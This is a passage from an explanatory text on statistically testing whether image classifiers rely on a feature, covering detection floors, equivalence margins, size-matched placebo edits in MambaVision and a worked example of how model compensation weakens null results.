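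SHAP may still do better than guessing on a typical network, since typical networks may be far from the theorem's worst case. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it scored 69%, well above the 40% expected from a random map. But the theorem means that a tester can't assume a high or low score answers a particular question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring features in groups can overcome it.

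The theorem doesn't apply to direct queries because they measure the behaviour in question. The tester runs each model at 0.5 and at 0.55 and sees whether the output rises, stays level or falls. The model's behaviour at 0.1 or 0.9 doesn't affect the result, whereas a complete score also depends on it.

With many features, the tester can't try every small change and has to sample them at random. If a fraction q of the possible changes would alter the output, n independent queries all miss them with probability (1 − q)^n. With q = 1%, 300 queries leave a 5% chance of missing the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise testers to define a concrete question and answer it by running the model repeatedly. The answer applies only to the edited inputs, so these have to resemble the inputs of interest.

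### What makes a null result informative

If those 300 queries find nothing, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than about 1% of the possible changes alter the output. This is a detection floor, the smallest effect that the test could reliably have found. For an average change in output over n inputs, the floor is approximately:

detection floor = 2.8 · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the change across inputs. A test at the usual 5% significance level detects an effect of this size about 80% of the time. Suppose the tester hides the owner in many dog photographs and finds that s is 0.10. The floor is then 0.028 with 100 photographs and 0.056 with 25.

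To claim that the owner makes no important difference, the tester also needs an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would still count as negligible. With a margin of 0.05, the tester can claim equivalence if the 90% interval for the average change lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. If the average change is 0.01, the interval runs from −0.007 to 0.027 with 100 photographs, and from −0.048 to 0.068 with 10. Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the result from 100 photographs supports the claim. The tester has to set the margin in advance, since otherwise it would be easy to see the second interval and decide that 0.07 is negligible.

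An edit can also disturb the model through its size alone. A tester can check for this by comparing the edit's effect with that of a placebo edit, which is equally large but leaves the feature in place, like Achara and colleagues' random masks. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applies this comparison to internal blocks of image classifiers instead of parts of the input. Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with its average, which changes the signal passing through the network. For the placebo, they shuffled the values of that change among the network's channels, so that it kept its size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed.

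Across 50,000 photographs, the real edits and the placebos lowered the accuracy of MambaVision-T, the smallest version of the network, by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the average difference in accuracy was −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points. This is within the 0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia set after a pilot but before the main runs, so they could claim equivalence. With the same procedure, they also found differences of up to 4.2 points for a block in one comparison network and 1.0 in another, which shows that the procedure can detect an effect.

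Kousar and Zia acknowledge that the margin was easier for MambaVision-T to meet because removing one of its blocks did only 0.34 points of damage on average, against 1.7 and 2.1 in the comparison networks. The share of the damage due to a block's content was about the same as in one of those networks. Removing all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision network did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together, and far more than placebos of the same size. Testing one block at a time therefore missed most of what the blocks did together, even when it gave a precise null result.

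Planting a feature tests whether the procedure would have found the real one, provided the two are about equally hard to find. The methods in Adebayo and colleagues' study could mark a visible tag but struggled with a blurred background, so success with the tag would have been poor evidence that they could detect the blur. If the model might have other evidence to use when the real feature is removed, it should also have some when the planted feature is removed. Zhou and colleagues' random labels remove every other source of evidence, which makes the correct answer certain but leaves the model no way to compensate for losing the planted feature.

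### A hundred models

In an invented example, a tester has 100 models, 50 of which rely on a feature. In trials with planted features that had no backup, the test had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. At the same rates, it would catch 40 of the 50 models that rely on the feature and wrongly flag 10 of the others. If those 50 models have backups that let them compensate for the edit, the test may catch only 20 of them.

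| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the feature, flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Rely on the feature, cleared | 10 | 30 |
| Don't rely on it, flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Don't rely on it, cleared | 40 | 40 |
| All cleared models | 50 | 70 |
| Share of cleared models that rely on it | 20% | 43% |

A model picked at random has a 50% chance of relying on the feature. If it passes the test, that chance falls to 20% without compensation but only to 43% with it. With compensation, a pass is therefore very weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on the feature, although a tester who trusted the trials would still report 20%. Compensation weakens a flag less, lowering the share of flagged models that rely on the feature from 80% to 67%.

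The figures also depend on how many models rely on the feature. If only 10 of the 100 did, the share of cleared models that rely on it would be 3% without compensation and 8% with compensation. The 8% is only slightly better than the 10% error rate from clearing every model without running the test.
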